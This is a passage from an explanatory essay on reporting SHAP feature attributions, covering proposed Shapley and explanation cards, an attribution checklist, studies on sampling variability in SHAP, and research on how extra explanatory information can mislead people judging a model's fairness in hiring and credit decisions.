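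A theorem in the same paper shows that SHAP becomes informative for trees of any depth if the provider guarantees that attributions stay within stated tolerances for similar people. The guarantee can be very weak. For someone with a score of 0.70, tolerances that add up to 0.69 are enough, although similar people could then score anywhere from 0.01 to 1. A useful card must therefore give the size of the tolerances and of the region where they apply.

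A Shapley card records how the analyst defined the game, while an explanation card lists in plain language the conclusions that hold in this case. The hiring audit needs both. It should report the conditional attribution of +0.2 together with the fact that switching A alone changes nobody's output.

Explanation cards take more work, because Günther and colleagues expect a separate design for each method and audience. They suggest the cards could help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirement that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. That requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027, and the technical standards are still being prepared.

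### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers who publish attributions mostly overlaps with the Shapley card, but it has no item for the purpose of the explanation. It also has items for the axioms the method satisfies, the random seeds, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Another item is a sanity check, such as replacing the model's learned weights with random ones. If the attributions hardly change, they don't depend on what the model learned.

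One of Sarpong and Commey's completed example checklists shows how easy it is to overlook sampling error. It covers a credit model with 14 features and uses 1,000 background records drawn from the training data. Under approximation, they report no sampling error because TreeSHAP's calculation is exact. But it is exact only for those 1,000 records, and another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. They offer the checklist as a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

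### Checks to expect beside the card

A card describes only one game, so readers also need to know how much the result depends on that game. The easiest way to check is to report results under a second fill-in rule, as the two hiring cards do together. If A's attribution is similar under both rules, the choice of rule matters little for that finding. A difference between them may mean that A has a proxy.

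The auditor should also report results for a second list of players. Adding a copy of A to the list lowers A's conditional attribution from 0.2 to 0.133, which shows readers that 0.2 is not a fixed property of A.

An audit needs repeated runs to measure sampling error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, with a new sample of 100 background records each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature changed at least once for 68% of people. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, it changed for 8%. The changes in the attributions looked negligible by a common measure of distance, but small changes can reorder features whose attributions are close.

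For one German Credit applicant, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, the number of existing loans ranked between 2nd and 11th across the five runs. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of each attribution and rank, which would fit in the last field of a Shapley card.

Larger background samples make runs agree more often. On the large credit dataset, the top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and 19% with 1,600. Agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy, though. Runs agreed much better when the researchers condensed the background data into 100 representative records. But for a decision tree, the top three features then differed from those found with the full background data in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for random samples.

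Finally, an audit should report the overall fairness gap alongside its decomposition. Someone who saw only A's marginal share of zero might think the employer treats the groups alike, although their invitation rates differ by 80 percentage points.

### The case against longer reports

All this makes a long report, and more information can make people worse at spotting discrimination. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts and similar candidates.

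The extra information was accurate but did not help people judge fairness. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. In the group with the least information, 43% reported a problem involving race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

This is more a warning about cards than a test of them. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model's flaws, such as the importance of race, which a good audit would report first. Their participants were also members of the public, not auditors. But a layperson may find a card's field on conditional fill-in as impressive and as unhelpful as those charts.

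Even relevant explanations may not reveal a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped participants recognise unfairness when a model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy. Participants who saw explanations also made decisions that were less equal between men and women. A report on the hiring model should therefore state that club membership is a proxy for A, rather than leave readers to infer it from two attributions.

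Pliatsika considers the objection that so many choices will overload people and that one standard configuration would be better. She replies that a standard hides the choices without removing them, and may not address the question people have. She is right about individual explanations, but a regulator comparing 50 employers has good reason to want the same game from each. The regulator could require one standard card and let employers add others. Applicants could get a few plain sentences and auditors the full card, which would also limit what outsiders can infer from it.

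Nobody has yet shown that either kind of card prevents misreadings. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and Pliatsika's case studies don't test readers. A company could also try 20 games and publish a card for only the most flattering one. Auditors could prevent this by committing to the card's fields before they see any results.

Even then, somebody has to decide which question matters. The employer and a rejected applicant could agree on every entry in both hiring cards and still disagree about whether club membership is a fair reason to interview someone.
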